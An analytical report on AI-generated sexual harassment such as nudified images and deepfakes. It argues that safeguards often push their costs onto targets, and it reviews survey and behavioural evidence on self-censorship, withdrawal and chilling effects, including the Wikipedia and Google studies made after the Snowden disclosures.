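# When AI safety protections shift their costs onto the people they protect

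## How a protection can cost the person it protects

Generated harassment is the abuse of a real person with images, video, audio or text made with artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known form is nudification, in which an AI tool turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual picture. These pictures are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is any nude or sexual image of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without their consent. Abusers also use AI to fake scenes of violence, write threats, and impersonate people with cloned voices or false accounts, and one campaign may combine several of these. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) describes how strangers harassed the Australian activist Caitlin Roper after her organisation campaigned against rape content in video games. They made a pornographic video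 with her face, sent her AI images of her own torture and murder, threatened to rape and kill her, and published her home address.

Making a fake image of someone no longer takes much skill. The tools are usually free, as UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, notes in its explainer *When justice fails* (2026), and a single public photograph is enough to work from. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute over eleven days. Removing fakes has not become easier at nearly the same rate. A person can make one in a minute and post it to five sites, but it still takes someone hours or days to find every copy and persuade every site to delete it.

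Systematic data on the prevalence and severity of such harms remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent reported being victims of such imagery. A newer survey, led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne, covered over 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven per cent had experienced at least one form of AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, including threats to release such an image, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). Growth probably explains part of the gap between the two surveys, but they covered different sets of countries, so the gap does not reliably measure it. The share may be larger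 among young people. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, found that AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse.

Recent findings on gender differ because they measure different things. In the RMIT survey, 10.2 per cent of men reported the abuse, against 3.8 per cent of women, although the women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. *Who Gets Deepfaked* (Shultz, 2026) searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and only nine men, or one in fourteen of the women and one in five hundred of the men. (The count includes leftover search results and pages that link a politician's biography to a nudifying app, so a fake picture need not exist in every case.) The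 survey covers what people know has happened to them, including blackmail in private messages, which some earlier studies found to be more common among men. The website search covers only what a stranger can find about people in public life. Men may well be threatened as often as women or more often, even though women in parliament appear on these websites far more often than their male colleagues.

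*Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that a fabricated sexual image also exposes women to a long-standing form of shaming and ostracism that has no equivalent for men. Attackers may intend this harm when they target women in politics and journalism. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes sexualised attacks on these women as a means of destroying their credibility and deterring them from taking part.

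### Safeguards and safety work

A safeguard is any feature, rule, service or habit meant to prevent or limit generated harassment. Examples include a filter inside an image generator, a law against sharing NCII, a privacy setting, and a football club's decision to stop posting team photos. A target is anyone an abuser aims at or who has reason to expect abuse. The definition includes people who only expect abuse because precautions burden them even if no one ever attacks them.

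Feminist research on violence against women calls this burden "safety work", a term Kelly introduced in 2012. In *Contested gendered space*, Vera-Gray and Kelly (2020) use it for what women do in advance to prevent violence. They write about streets and buses, where safety work includes taking a longer route home, wearing headphones and texting to say that one has arrived. They distinguish it from "violence work", the labour of rebuilding one's life after violence. Applied to generated harassment, safety work is the time, attention and planning that people spend on avoiding abuse.

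Most of the precautions women take against attack go unseen, for a reason Vera-Gray and Kelly give that applies just as well online. When a precaution works, nothing happens, so an onlooker can conclude that nothing was going to happen, but when it fails, the same onlooker asks why the woman was not more careful. Vera-Gray and Kelly add that precautions may reduce the number of recorded attacks. This would help explain an old puzzle in criminology, which is why women report more fear of crime than men but appear less often in the crime figures. A low count of victims can therefore mean either that a place is safe or that the people most at risk have stopped going there.

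Far more people take precautions online than report AI-generated abuse. *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024) describes a British survey of 1,992 adults, in which 89 per cent of women and 81 per cent of men had at some point made an account or page private. Many will have had reasons other than harassment, but women used each of the seven safety features in the survey more than men did.

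Some precautions consist of saying less. A chilling effect is a drop in lawful speech or participation caused by fear of the consequences. It can be self-censorship, where a person stays but holds back things she would have said or posted, or withdrawal, where she reduces or ends her involvement in a platform, a role or public activity.

### Who bears the cost

Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a tax. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) start from the point that the person legally required to pay a tax may not be the person whose welfare falls. Suppose a government puts a 10 per cent tax on the sellers of butter and the shop price then rises by 8 per cent. The sellers send the money to the treasury, but the buyers bear four-fifths of the burden. In the textbook model, the side that finds it harder to change its behaviour bears the larger share.

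The work of enforcing a safeguard can fall on the person it protects. In October 2025 Italy made it a crime to spread deepfakes, which are realistic AI forgeries of a person. The state is formally responsible for enforcement, but as Shultz points out, no case starts until the victim files a complaint. The Take It Down Act in the United States requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, but someone has to find the image and report it first. Many victims never report the abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), which covers abuse with or without AI, found that 30.9 per cent of victims had told no one.

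Burden shifting means placing the burden of a safeguard on the target instead of the perpetrator, the platform or the model maker (the company or group that builds the AI). It can happen without anyone intending it. The target is the one who acts because she loses something with every day of delay and can't change her face, while a platform loses little by waiting and a perpetrator can open another account.

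Safeguards are only partly like taxes. Their burden shifts through forms, default settings and deadlines rather than through prices. The total burden can also depend on who does the work, since one automated search by a platform may replace thousands of searches by hand. *Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) reviews mounting evidence that even for taxes, contrary to the textbook model, legal responsibility affects who bears the burden. A law that makes the platform responsible for a safeguard may therefore change who bears its burden, but the wording of the law is poor evidence that it has.

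The costs that can land on a target are of several kinds:

- Time. She learns the settings, searches for copies and files reports. UN Women calls it unrealistic to expect survivors to track down every copy across many platforms, which is nonetheless what happens.
- Money, for a lawyer, a monitoring service or unpaid days off work.
- Lost audience or income. A locked account keeps out strangers, and strangers include future clients, readers and voters.
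- Lost speech: the opinion she does not post, the photograph she leaves out, the candidacy she declines.
- Disclosure of private data. A complaint may put her name on an official record, and a removal form may ask for her contact details at the moment when she least wants to hand them out.
- Repeated exposure to the abuse. UN Women describes survivors who have to view and describe the images again and again for police, lawyers and moderators.

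Reducing one of these burdens can add to another. Paying a service to search for copies spares her some of the time and exposure, but only if she has the money.

### Two sources of silence

When a target of abuse goes quiet, the cause may be abuse she has already received or abuse she fears. It may also be the safeguard, if she has followed advice or changed a setting and fewer people now hear from her. These causes are easy to confuse because they look the same from outside. Stevens and colleagues, for instance, asked people how their fears of online harm affected what they did, and many answered that they shared fewer photographs or opinions. A woman who posts less out of fear would give that answer, and so, quite possibly, would one who posts less on the advice of a police leaflet.

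Such advice is common. Shultz cites warnings from the British and Australian governments in July 2026, part of a wider series of official appeals to parents, schools and sports teams to be careful about posting pictures of children. A parent who then deletes the family album has lost something, even though no one has abused the child. The two sources also overlap, because a public warning can spread fear along with the advice. When Stevens and colleagues asked where people's fears came from, 65 per cent of women named the media and 30 per cent named their own experience.

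A little notation helps to keep them distinct. Let P₀ be how much a person would take part online if there were no threat of abuse, P₁ how much with the threat but without the safeguard, and P₂ how much with both. Then

P₀ − P₂ = (P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂).

The left side is the whole loss, the first bracket is the part due to the abuse, and the second is the part due to the safeguard. The second bracket can be negative, which means the safeguard has restored some speech, even if the person still says less than she would without the threat.

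The claim that a protection does harm is a claim about P₁ − P₂, the part of the lost speech that the protection itself causes. Showing that targets speak less than they used to is not enough, because the abuse alone might account for the whole loss. Even a positive P₁ − P₂ does not settle whether the protection is worthwhile. Many people who lock their accounts are glad they did. A precaution that reduces speech can be worthwhile if it prevents something worse and no less restrictive protection would have worked as well.

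The abuser is to blame rather than the safeguard, since nobody would need the safeguard without the abuser. But a school or platform choosing between two safeguards can't remove the abuser, so the second bracket is what matters for its decision.

### A teacher's photograph

In an invented case, Ms Hale teaches mathematics at an American high school and runs a small video channel of revision lessons, which brings her some private pupils. A former colleague copies her portrait from the school website, puts it through a nudifying app and posts the result on a large platform and in a group chat. (Victims typically know their abuser. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that partners and ex-partners are the most common perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse generally.) The work then divides as follows.

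| Party | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Upload one photograph and post the result twice. After that nothing, unless investigators identify him. |
| Model maker | Nothing. Ms Hale does not know which app made the picture, and no one informs the company. |
| Platform | Provide a form, check her request and delete the copy she reported within 48 hours. |
| Ms Hale | Look at the picture, save evidence and search for copies. File a request for each one, with her name and contact details. Explain the matter to her head teacher and describe the image to the police. Search again the following week. |

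The platform is formally responsible for removing the picture, but she puts in nearly all the hours, and she has to make the disclosure and look at the picture repeatedly. The form doesn't cover the group chat at all.

The school now advises her to make her channel private. Before the picture appeared she posted twenty lessons a month, and a few months later she posts nine. If she would have posted twelve without the advice, because she dreaded being looked at, then the former colleague's abuse accounts for eight of the eleven missing lessons and the advice for three. Had the school offered to run the searches for her instead, she might have posted fifteen, three more than with no safeguard but still five fewer than before the picture appeared.

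Someone watching the channel sees only the twenty and the nine. The twelve has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from similar teachers whose schools gave no such advice, or from an experiment that gives the advice to only some people.

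## What surveys show about withdrawal and self-censorship

Women avoided certain streets and meetings to escape harassment long before privacy settings existed. Withdrawal also offers some protection online, because a person who posts nothing gives an abuser less to copy or attack. The protection is incomplete, since old photographs stay online and other people post new ones. (Ms Hale's portrait came from her school's website.) Withdrawal requires no law, software or help from a company, so nearly all of the burden falls on the target.

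Nobody keeps a record of people who withdraw or censor themselves, and there are few official records even of the abuse. German police statistics follow the sections of the criminal code and have no category for deepfakes, according to the German government's reply to a parliamentary question, *Deepfakes, digitale Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzungen und Wirksamkeit bestehender rechtlicher Instrumente* (2026). Much of the evidence on withdrawal therefore comes from surveys that ask people whether they have held back.

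### Women in public life

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study for UN Women, surveyed journalists, activists, human rights defenders, writers and other public communicators between August and November 2025. It received 1,588 valid responses and analysed those from the 874 people who answered all the key questions, including 641 women from 119 countries. Of these women, 41 per cent said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19 per cent said they did so at work.

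Online violence here includes insults, threats, surveillance and the publishing of home addresses as well as faked images. One in four of the women had experienced abuse that involved AI, and 6 per cent had been the subject of deepfakes or other manipulated images. Even if every woman who experienced AI-assisted abuse censors herself, about 16 of the 41 percentage points must come from women who reported none themselves. The 41 per cent figure measures the effect of online abuse in general, and the share due to AI-generated harassment is unknown.

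Posetti and colleagues used purposive sampling, approaching people because they belonged to the group of interest, and snowball sampling, in which participants pass the questionnaire on. They distributed it through UN Women, UNESCO (the UN's cultural agency), the International Center for Journalists and organisations that work on gender equality and journalists' safety. This was a sensible approach, because there is no list of the world's women activists to sample at random, and many of them have good reason to ignore a link from a stranger. But women who have suffered abuse have more reason than others to open and finish such a questionnaire, which would push the figures up. The figures would also miss some of the women who left journalism or activism because of abuse, since they have probably left many of these networks too, and that would push the figures down. Posetti and colleagues say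 that the results do not generalise.

Half of the writers and public communicators censored themselves on social media, as did 45 per cent of the journalists and 43 per cent of the activists and human rights defenders. All three figures are higher than the 41 per cent for the whole sample, which is possible because women could choose more than one profession and were counted in each. The most likely explanation is that women with several public roles censored themselves more than the rest.

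In each profession, about half as many women censored themselves at work as on social media. For journalists, self-censorship at work is more serious because readers lose their reporting as well as their opinions. An Indian environmental journalist told Posetti and colleagues that right-wing groups had called her a traitor in thousands of forwarded messages and that local operatives had then confronted her relatives. She and her coworkers have withdrawn from investigative reporting. Another woman, a journalist and community organiser, resigned in December 2023 and now lives on rice porridge.

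### A rise from 30 to 45 per cent

Posetti and colleagues also compared their 2025 results for women journalists with a similar survey from 2020, published by UNESCO. In 2020, 30 per cent of 714 women journalists and media workers said they censored themselves on social media. In 2025, 45 per cent of 351 did.

To check whether chance could produce such a gap, they ran a two-proportion z-test. The method is to assume that the true rate was the same in both years, estimate that rate from the two samples together, and work out how far apart two random samples of these sizes would usually land. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of women, and p the share in both samples combined. Then

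z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ].

The percentages correspond to 214 of 714 women and 159 of 351, so p is 373/1,065, or 0.350. The shares differ by 0.1533 and the denominator is 0.0311, which gives z = 4.93. Posetti and colleagues report −4.93 because they subtracted in the other order. If nothing had changed between the two years, fewer than one in a million pairs of random samples would differ by at least this much.

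Neither sample was random, however, and the two overlap because the researchers also invited women from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in later research. The formula treats the samples as independent. The overlap by itself probably makes the test too conservative. Since people tend to answer similarly both times, the true noise is smaller than the formula assumes. Snowball sampling has the opposite effect. Friends and colleagues resemble one another, so 351 women recruited through each other provide less information than 351 strangers would. Even so, the result would lose its statistical significance only if the effective sample sizes were less than about a sixth of the actual ones.

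A change in who answered is a bigger worry, and a larger sample would not fix it. Suppose that in both years 60 per cent of women who had been through a serious campaign of abuse censored themselves, compared with 20 per cent of other respondents. If the share of respondents who had been through such a campaign rose from 25 to 62.5 per cent, the overall rate would rise from 30 to 45 per cent even if no woman changed her habits. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily explain part of the rise, because the returning women were volunteers with five more years of exposure. The z-test therefore rules out chance only under sampling conditions that the surveys did not meet. Self-censorship has probably grown among the women these networks reach, but the 15-point rise is a poor estimate of how much it has grown among women journalists generally.

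In the same survey, the share of women journalists who agreed that they had referred an incident to the police rose from 11 to 22 per cent. The statement set no time limit, which further weakens the comparison, because a woman who answered in both years could change from no to yes but hardly back again.

### Politicians who think about leaving

*Angegriffen & alleingelassen* makes it possible to compare women with men. The Technical University of Munich, working with the German human rights organisation HateAid, surveyed 1,114 politically engaged people between April and October 2024 and interviewed twelve. Two thirds of the respondents were politicians, from local councils up to the European Parliament, and most of the others were activists. This sample is not representative either. About 63 per cent of the women and 53 per cent of the men had experienced digital violence.

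Among those who had experienced abuse, 66 per cent of the women and 53 per cent of the men then restricted their use of social media. Multiplying these rates by the share who experienced abuse gives about 42 per cent of all the women surveyed and 28 per cent of all the men. Most of that difference arises because women who experienced abuse were more likely to restrict their use, and the rest because more women experienced it. The kind of abuse also differed, which may explain part of the reaction. Nearly a quarter of the women had received threats of sexual violence, against 3 per cent of the men, while men more often received threats of other physical violence.

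The study also asked about steps that people had only considered. Among those who had experienced digital violence, 49 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men at least sometimes thought about declining positions that attract a lot of it. Twenty-two per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men had thought about leaving politics. One federal politician told the interviewers that she was going to step down, but thoughts of leaving are weak evidence of departures, since people in demanding jobs often think about quitting. Still, a survey question is one of the few ways to learn that someone privately decided against running.

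It is also hard to tell how much these reactions are caused by digital abuse, because 71 per cent of the people who had experienced it also reported violence offline, compared with 47 per cent of those who had not. A councillor who has experienced both may post less because a man waited outside her office.

### When targets go to the police

A quarter of the women in the UN Women sample had reported online violence to the police. Of those women, according to Posetti and colleagues, 10 per cent said the authorities had successfully brought charges, and 27 per cent said the authorities were reluctant or refused to investigate. About 24 per cent felt blamed for the abuse, for example when an officer asked what they had done to trigger it. The same share said they were made to feel responsible for protecting themselves by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects in public, moving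 to a less visible role or taking leave from their careers.

That last finding is direct evidence of burden shifting by an institution meant to protect people, but it represents very few people. A quarter of 641 is about 160 women. If they are the base for the figure, as seems to be the case, 24 per cent is about 38 women, and the 10 per cent who saw charges is 16. Even in a random sample of 160, a result of 24 per cent would be compatible with a true rate between about 17 and 31 per cent. And because the whole sample comes from 119 countries, the 38 women dealt with many different police forces. The finding establishes that officers in several places respond in this way, but gives almost no indication of how common it is in any one of them.

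Women in public life also go to the police far more often than other people. *Ergebnisse der Dunkelfeldstudie „Lebenssituation, Sicherheit und Belastung im Alltag (LeSuBiA)“ I* (Leitgöb-Guzy and Bieber, 2026) presents the first results of LeSuBiA, a representative survey of 15,479 people in Germany that ran from July 2023 to January 2025 under two federal ministries and the Federal Criminal Police Office. The federal government told parliament that only 2.4 per cent of the women and 0.9 per cent of the men who had experienced digital violence in the narrower sense reported it to the police. In the Munich study, 30 per cent of those affected had filed a criminal complaint. Public figures may suffer worse abuse or have support from lawyers and employers. Some also have a practical reason to file a complaint, even if they don't greatly trust the police. A civil claim requires the abuser's name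 and address, and because abusers hide behind pseudonyms, German victims often file a criminal complaint first to find out whom to sue.

British evidence from the general population is consistent with the UN Women findings. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026) gives the main results of a September 2026 report by Refuge, a charity that supports survivors of domestic abuse, and the End Violence Against Women Coalition (EVAW). The report draws on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 women aged 16 and over. Eighteen per cent of the women had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, rising to 31 per cent among those aged 16 to 24. Most women who experienced online violence reported it neither to a platform nor to the police. Of the small group who did go to the police, 17 per cent said there had been no investigation. Some women who sought help were told to adapt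 their own behaviour.

Hackers took intimate pictures of a woman the article calls Jane from her private messages and posted them on a website, where strangers used her personal details to contact her. The police gave her a safety leaflet, told her to ask the technology companies for help but to expect little from them, and closed the case. They also warned her that looking for where the images had spread might break the law, although removal requests depend on someone finding the copies. Jane has since moved more of her life offline. She also hired a law firm, Leigh Day, which got the police to reopen the case and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to open a formal investigation.

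On 7 October 2026 the same firm, with the Centre for Women's Justice and the campaign group #NotYourPorn, submitted a super-complaint, a formal way to challenge systemic failures in policing in England and Wales. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* describes a case based on testimony from more than 100 survivors and data from police forces. Survivors who support a complaint are likely to have had bad experiences, so the police data should be the better guide to how typical those experiences are. NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), a national policing document, lists image-based abuse among five critical threat areas and acknowledges that many victims never report and that online harm in particular stays hidden.

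### Silence among people no one has attacked

The surveys of public figures mostly concern people who have already experienced abuse. By contrast, in September 2026 the Deutscher Frauenrat, the umbrella body of German women's organisations, published a representative survey of 1,380 women aged 18 to 74. Two thirds of them, and more than three quarters of the young women, had changed their online behaviour because they worried about digital violence, according to Deutscher Frauenrat's *Digitale Gewalt lässt Frauen online verstummen*. They shared fewer pictures, gave up some online activities or withdrew from digital spaces.

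Sittenauer (2026), in *Weniger Posts*, reports that 67 per cent of the ordinary German women surveyed shared fewer pictures and less personal information. That is a larger share than the 41 per cent of women in public life who censor themselves, although one would expect the reverse. The most likely reason is that the two surveys counted different things. A woman can share less about herself and still say everything she thinks. The Frauenrat's title refers to women falling silent, which goes further than this finding. Security experts also recommend that everybody share less personal information, for reasons unrelated to sexual violence.

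Still, the survey is good evidence that worry spreads far beyond people who have been attacked. In a representative survey by Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, 25 per cent of people aged 16 and over said they had ever experienced digital violence, from insults to deepfakes. If the rate among women is similar, and all of those women changed their behaviour, subtracting them still leaves about 40 per cent of women who changed theirs without any such experience. The two surveys differ in their questions and samples, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. ntv's *Frauenrat* (2026) also stresses that many women grow quieter even when they only hear of cases from others.

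This chilling of bystanders can be rational. Suppose a woman posts something when its value to her, b, is greater than the chance of abuse, p, multiplied by the harm the abuse would do, h. When a single photograph is enough to make a fake nude, p rises for everyone whose face is online. A news report about a stranger's case can raise her estimate of p or h even if nothing has happened to her. Since h is very large and the value of most posts is small, a slight increase in p can be enough to stop her from posting. The model also predicts that people will give up holiday pictures and passing remarks, which they value little, before they give up a campaign or a livelihood.

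Bystanders may account for most of the lost speech even though each of them loses little. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 women would each post ten times a month. If 50 of them suffer abuse and post half as often, 250 posts are lost each month. If 500 others only hear about the abuse and drop one post in ten, another 500 are lost. Even excellent support for victims would not restore those 500 posts, because the women who withheld them are not victims and will never contact a helpline or the police.

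The Munich researchers made their sample broad to learn whether abuse that people have only seen happen to politicians affects those who might one day stand for office. The figures above on restricting and quitting do not measure that effect, because they come from people with experience of digital violence. The survey by Stevens and colleagues comes closer, because it found that women named the media as a source of their fears about twice as often as their own experience.

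### Why counts of deepfake victims differ

Surveys disagree widely about how common the abuse is, which matters if most of the worry comes from hearing about abuse. In the Frauenrat's poll, one in five German women aged 18 to 39 said they had been confronted with sexualised deepfakes of themselves. The figure was 6 per cent in the UN Women sample and lower in other surveys.

| Survey | People asked | Experience counted | Share |
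|---|---|---|---|
| LeSuBiA | Women in Germany | Manipulation of information or images about them online, last five years | 0.7% |
| Umbach, Henry and colleagues | Adults in ten countries | Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery | 2.2% |
| RMIT University | Women in Australia, Britain and the US | AI-generated image abuse since turning 18, including threats | 3.8% |
| Posetti and colleagues | Women in public life, 119 countries | Deepfakes or manipulated images or video | 6% |
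| Deutscher Frauenrat | Women in Germany aged 18 to 39 | Sexualised deepfakes of themselves | 20% |

Age explains a good part of the gap. Women under 40 make up a little over a third of German women between 18 and 74, so if no woman over 40 had reported a deepfake, the rate for all ages would be about 7 per cent, close to the UN Women figure. Younger people report much more digital violence of every kind. In Bitkom's survey, 43 per cent of those aged 16 to 29 had experienced it. *Faktendossier zu häuslicher Gewalt* (2026), a fact sheet from the German psychotherapists' association bvvp, cites LeSuBiA figures showing that 20 per cent of all women had experienced digital violence in the previous five years, compared with more than 60 per cent of those aged 16 and 17.

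Age cannot explain why the Frauenrat's figure was 7 per cent and LeSuBiA's 0.7 in the same country. Nor can the wording, since LeSuBiA's question was broader and should have produced the higher figure. Timing must explain part of the gap. The LeSuBiA interviews ended in January 2025, a year before Grok users flooded X with sexualised pictures, and the Frauenrat published its results eight months after that. The context of the question also matters. LeSuBiA's question came in the middle of a long interview about safety in everyday life, whereas the Frauenrat's survey was about digital sexual violence, a subject that can attract people who have experiences to report.

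Mistaken answers distort counts of rare events more than counts of common ones. If 3 per cent of young women have really found deepfakes of themselves, and 5 per cent of the others say they have by mistake or on suspicion, the survey will show nearly 8 per cent, and most of the women it counts will not be victims. An error of that size would hardly change the finding that two thirds of women have changed their behaviour. Surveys can also miss victims, because a woman cannot report a fake she has never seen.

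One in five is therefore a doubtful estimate of how many young German women have found such images, and 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low for 2026. Comparisons within one survey are safer. In the UN Women sample, nearly 10 per cent of writers and public communicators reported deepfakes or manipulated images, compared with 5 per cent of journalists, and both groups answered the same question in the same months. The true rate matters less for the chilling effect, because a woman who believes that a fake of her exists has the same reason to stop posting whether or not she is right.

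### What people cannot report about their own silence

Nearly all these figures are counts of people, and none measures how much speech was lost. A woman who leaves out one holiday picture and a woman who closes an account with 50,000 readers can give the same answer. A survey of teachers would record Ms Hale as one "yes", although her pupils had lost eleven lessons a month. Asking people how much they held back would help only a little, because few can remember how many posts they did not write. Records of behaviour and experiments are better suited to measuring the amount.

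The cause of withdrawal and self-censorship is also uncertain. Posetti and colleagues asked women to tick the ways they had reacted to online violence, so the survey counts every tick as an effect of that violence. Some of these women may also have tired of a platform, moved their conversations to private groups or taken a job with stricter rules about posting. People don't always know why they do less of something, and a questionnaire about abuse encourages them to name abuse as the reason.

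Self-reports are weakest at showing whether the abuse or the advice made women go silent. In the earlier notation, a survey can find people for whom P₀ − P₂ is greater than zero, but dividing that loss between the abuse and the safeguard also requires P₁. The only figure on pressure to withdraw in these surveys covers the 38 or so women whom the police made to feel responsible, and it is unknown how many of them gave in. Pollsters could ask women whether anyone had advised them to post less, who it was, and whether they would have posted less anyway, though answers to the last question would still be guesses about a situation they were never in.

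## What behaviour shows about lost participation

Records of posts, edits, searches and page views show how much activity fell, but not how much there would have been otherwise. Researchers have to estimate that from a comparison group.

### Measuring a change against a comparison group

The usual method is the difference-in-differences estimate. Let A₁ and A₂ be the average activity of the affected people before and after some event, and C₁ and C₂ the averages in a comparison group over the same months. The estimated effect is

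δ = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

or the change among those affected minus the change in the comparison group. Suppose abusers post faked images of a hundred local councillors, who wrote 30 posts a month beforehand and write 18 afterwards. Similar councillors go from 30 to 26 because an election campaign has ended. The first group dropped twelve posts, but four of those would have gone anyway, so the estimate is −8.

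The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the abuse. Nobody can observe that, although researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption for harassment. Abusers tend to target people when they are most visible, and a councillor who posts heavily during a public row would post less a month later even if nobody attacked her. This makes abuse look more harmful than it is. Fear among bystanders makes it look less harmful. If the comparison councillors dropped two of their four posts because they had heard about the fakes, the true effect on the targets is −10, so the estimate of −8 is too small and also leaves out the posts that the bystanders withheld.

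The effects of abuse on careers are harder to estimate than its effects on posting. A councillor decides only once every few years whether to stand again, so there may be no earlier decision to compare with. Researchers can still compare how often councillors who suffered abuse leave with how often others do, but abusers concentrate on people in exposed positions, who may have other reasons to leave early.

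### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

The best-known behavioural measurements of chilling effects concern government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about its mass collection of internet data. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. He added up the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 articles matching terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, such as "car bomb" and "Pakistan".

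His design is an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Dₜ + error.

Here Yₜ is the number of views in month t, t₀ is the month of the event, and Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the jump or drop at the event, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. A lasting chilling effect would make both β₂ and β₃ negative.

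The first result was a sudden drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. The article on Hamas distorted this result because readers had rushed to it during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. It received more than 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the drop was 24 per cent, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000.

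Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15 per cent that June. Penney therefore narrowed the set to the 30 articles that online raters found most sensitive and compared them with articles that should not worry anyone. Views of the 30 articles dropped by 26 per cent. The table gives the sudden change in each comparison group. The figures for the most popular articles and the full security group are calculated from his coefficients.

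| Comparison group | Its change in June 2013 | Extra drop in the sensitive articles |
|---|---|---|
| 23 articles on domestic security | −19% | 7 points |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | 11 points |
| 26 of the most popular articles | −7% | 19 points |
| 25 articles on domestic security, before he removed two outliers | −3% | 23 points |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | −2% | 24 points |

The sensitive articles lost more readers than every comparison group, which supports a chilling effect. But the estimated effect ranges from 7 to 24 points, and removing two articles from the security group shifts it across most of that range. Penney describes the 19 per cent drop in this smaller group as statistically insignificant, although his results give it a p-value of 0.010. After he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last, the drop shrank to 7 per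 cent and was no longer significant.

### The dispute over the Wikipedia figures

The study later received unusually close scrutiny because the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, called Penney as an expert in its lawsuit against the NSA. The US Department of Justice hired a statistician to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, points out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and only two in May, so the disclosures cannot have started most of the declines.

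This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because monthly readership is erratic and a single news story can determine an article's busiest month. Still, if nothing had changed over the 32 months, about 25 of the 48 articles would have peaked in the 17 months before the disclosures, and 37 did. Readership therefore seems to have declined, and the main disagreement is about when and why.

Salzberg has a better argument about timing. Excluding the Hamas article, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. When he moved the break in Penney's model to May, the model still produced a significant reversal. If a model has a single break at a date the researcher chooses, a gradual rise and fall can look like a sudden change at any of several nearby dates. Salzberg also objects that only half the monthly figures lie within the 95 per cent band around the trend lines.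 This is not a flaw if the band shows the uncertainty of the trend line, as such bands usually do, because individual months vary more widely than that.

The comparison groups are also a poor guide to how views of the sensitive articles would have changed without the disclosures, because the trends already differed before June 2013. Views of the sensitive articles were rising, while those of the infrastructure articles were falling and those of the security articles had no clear trend. Salzberg also followed the articles to November 2018, which required joining two sets of data across a ten-month gap, and found that median views often exceeded the level of June 2013. This is evidence against a permanent chill, but not against a temporary one. Salzberg made clear in the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that he was not attacking interrupted time series in general.

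*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) defends adding the articles' views together, because the data for single articles are noisy. Penney notes that the four examples Salzberg chose to plot, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were among the least sensitive in the set. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June 2013 and then fell abruptly.

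A chilling effect should produce a larger fall for more sensitive subjects, but a bombing in April would produce a similar pattern, as people looked up explosives and then lost interest. Penney replaced the April spike for ammonium nitrate with the average of the neighbouring months and still found a drop, but this does not account for interest that faded more slowly. The disclosures probably did put some readers off, since the sensitive articles lost more views than every comparison group, but how many readers and for how long is uncertain.

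### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) studied the same disclosures with a design closer to difference-in-differences. They collected weekly figures for 282 search terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, and some were embarrassing subjects suggested by a group of young adults. Google's 50 most popular searches of the year served as a rough control. Close to 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

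Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. In the United States these were the main terms affected, but in the other countries searches on personally sensitive subjects fell too. Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for other periods to check for similar drops when nothing had happened, and they controlled for the amount of news coverage. Penney's model had no such control, so the Google result is less vulnerable to the effects of an event like the Boston bombing.

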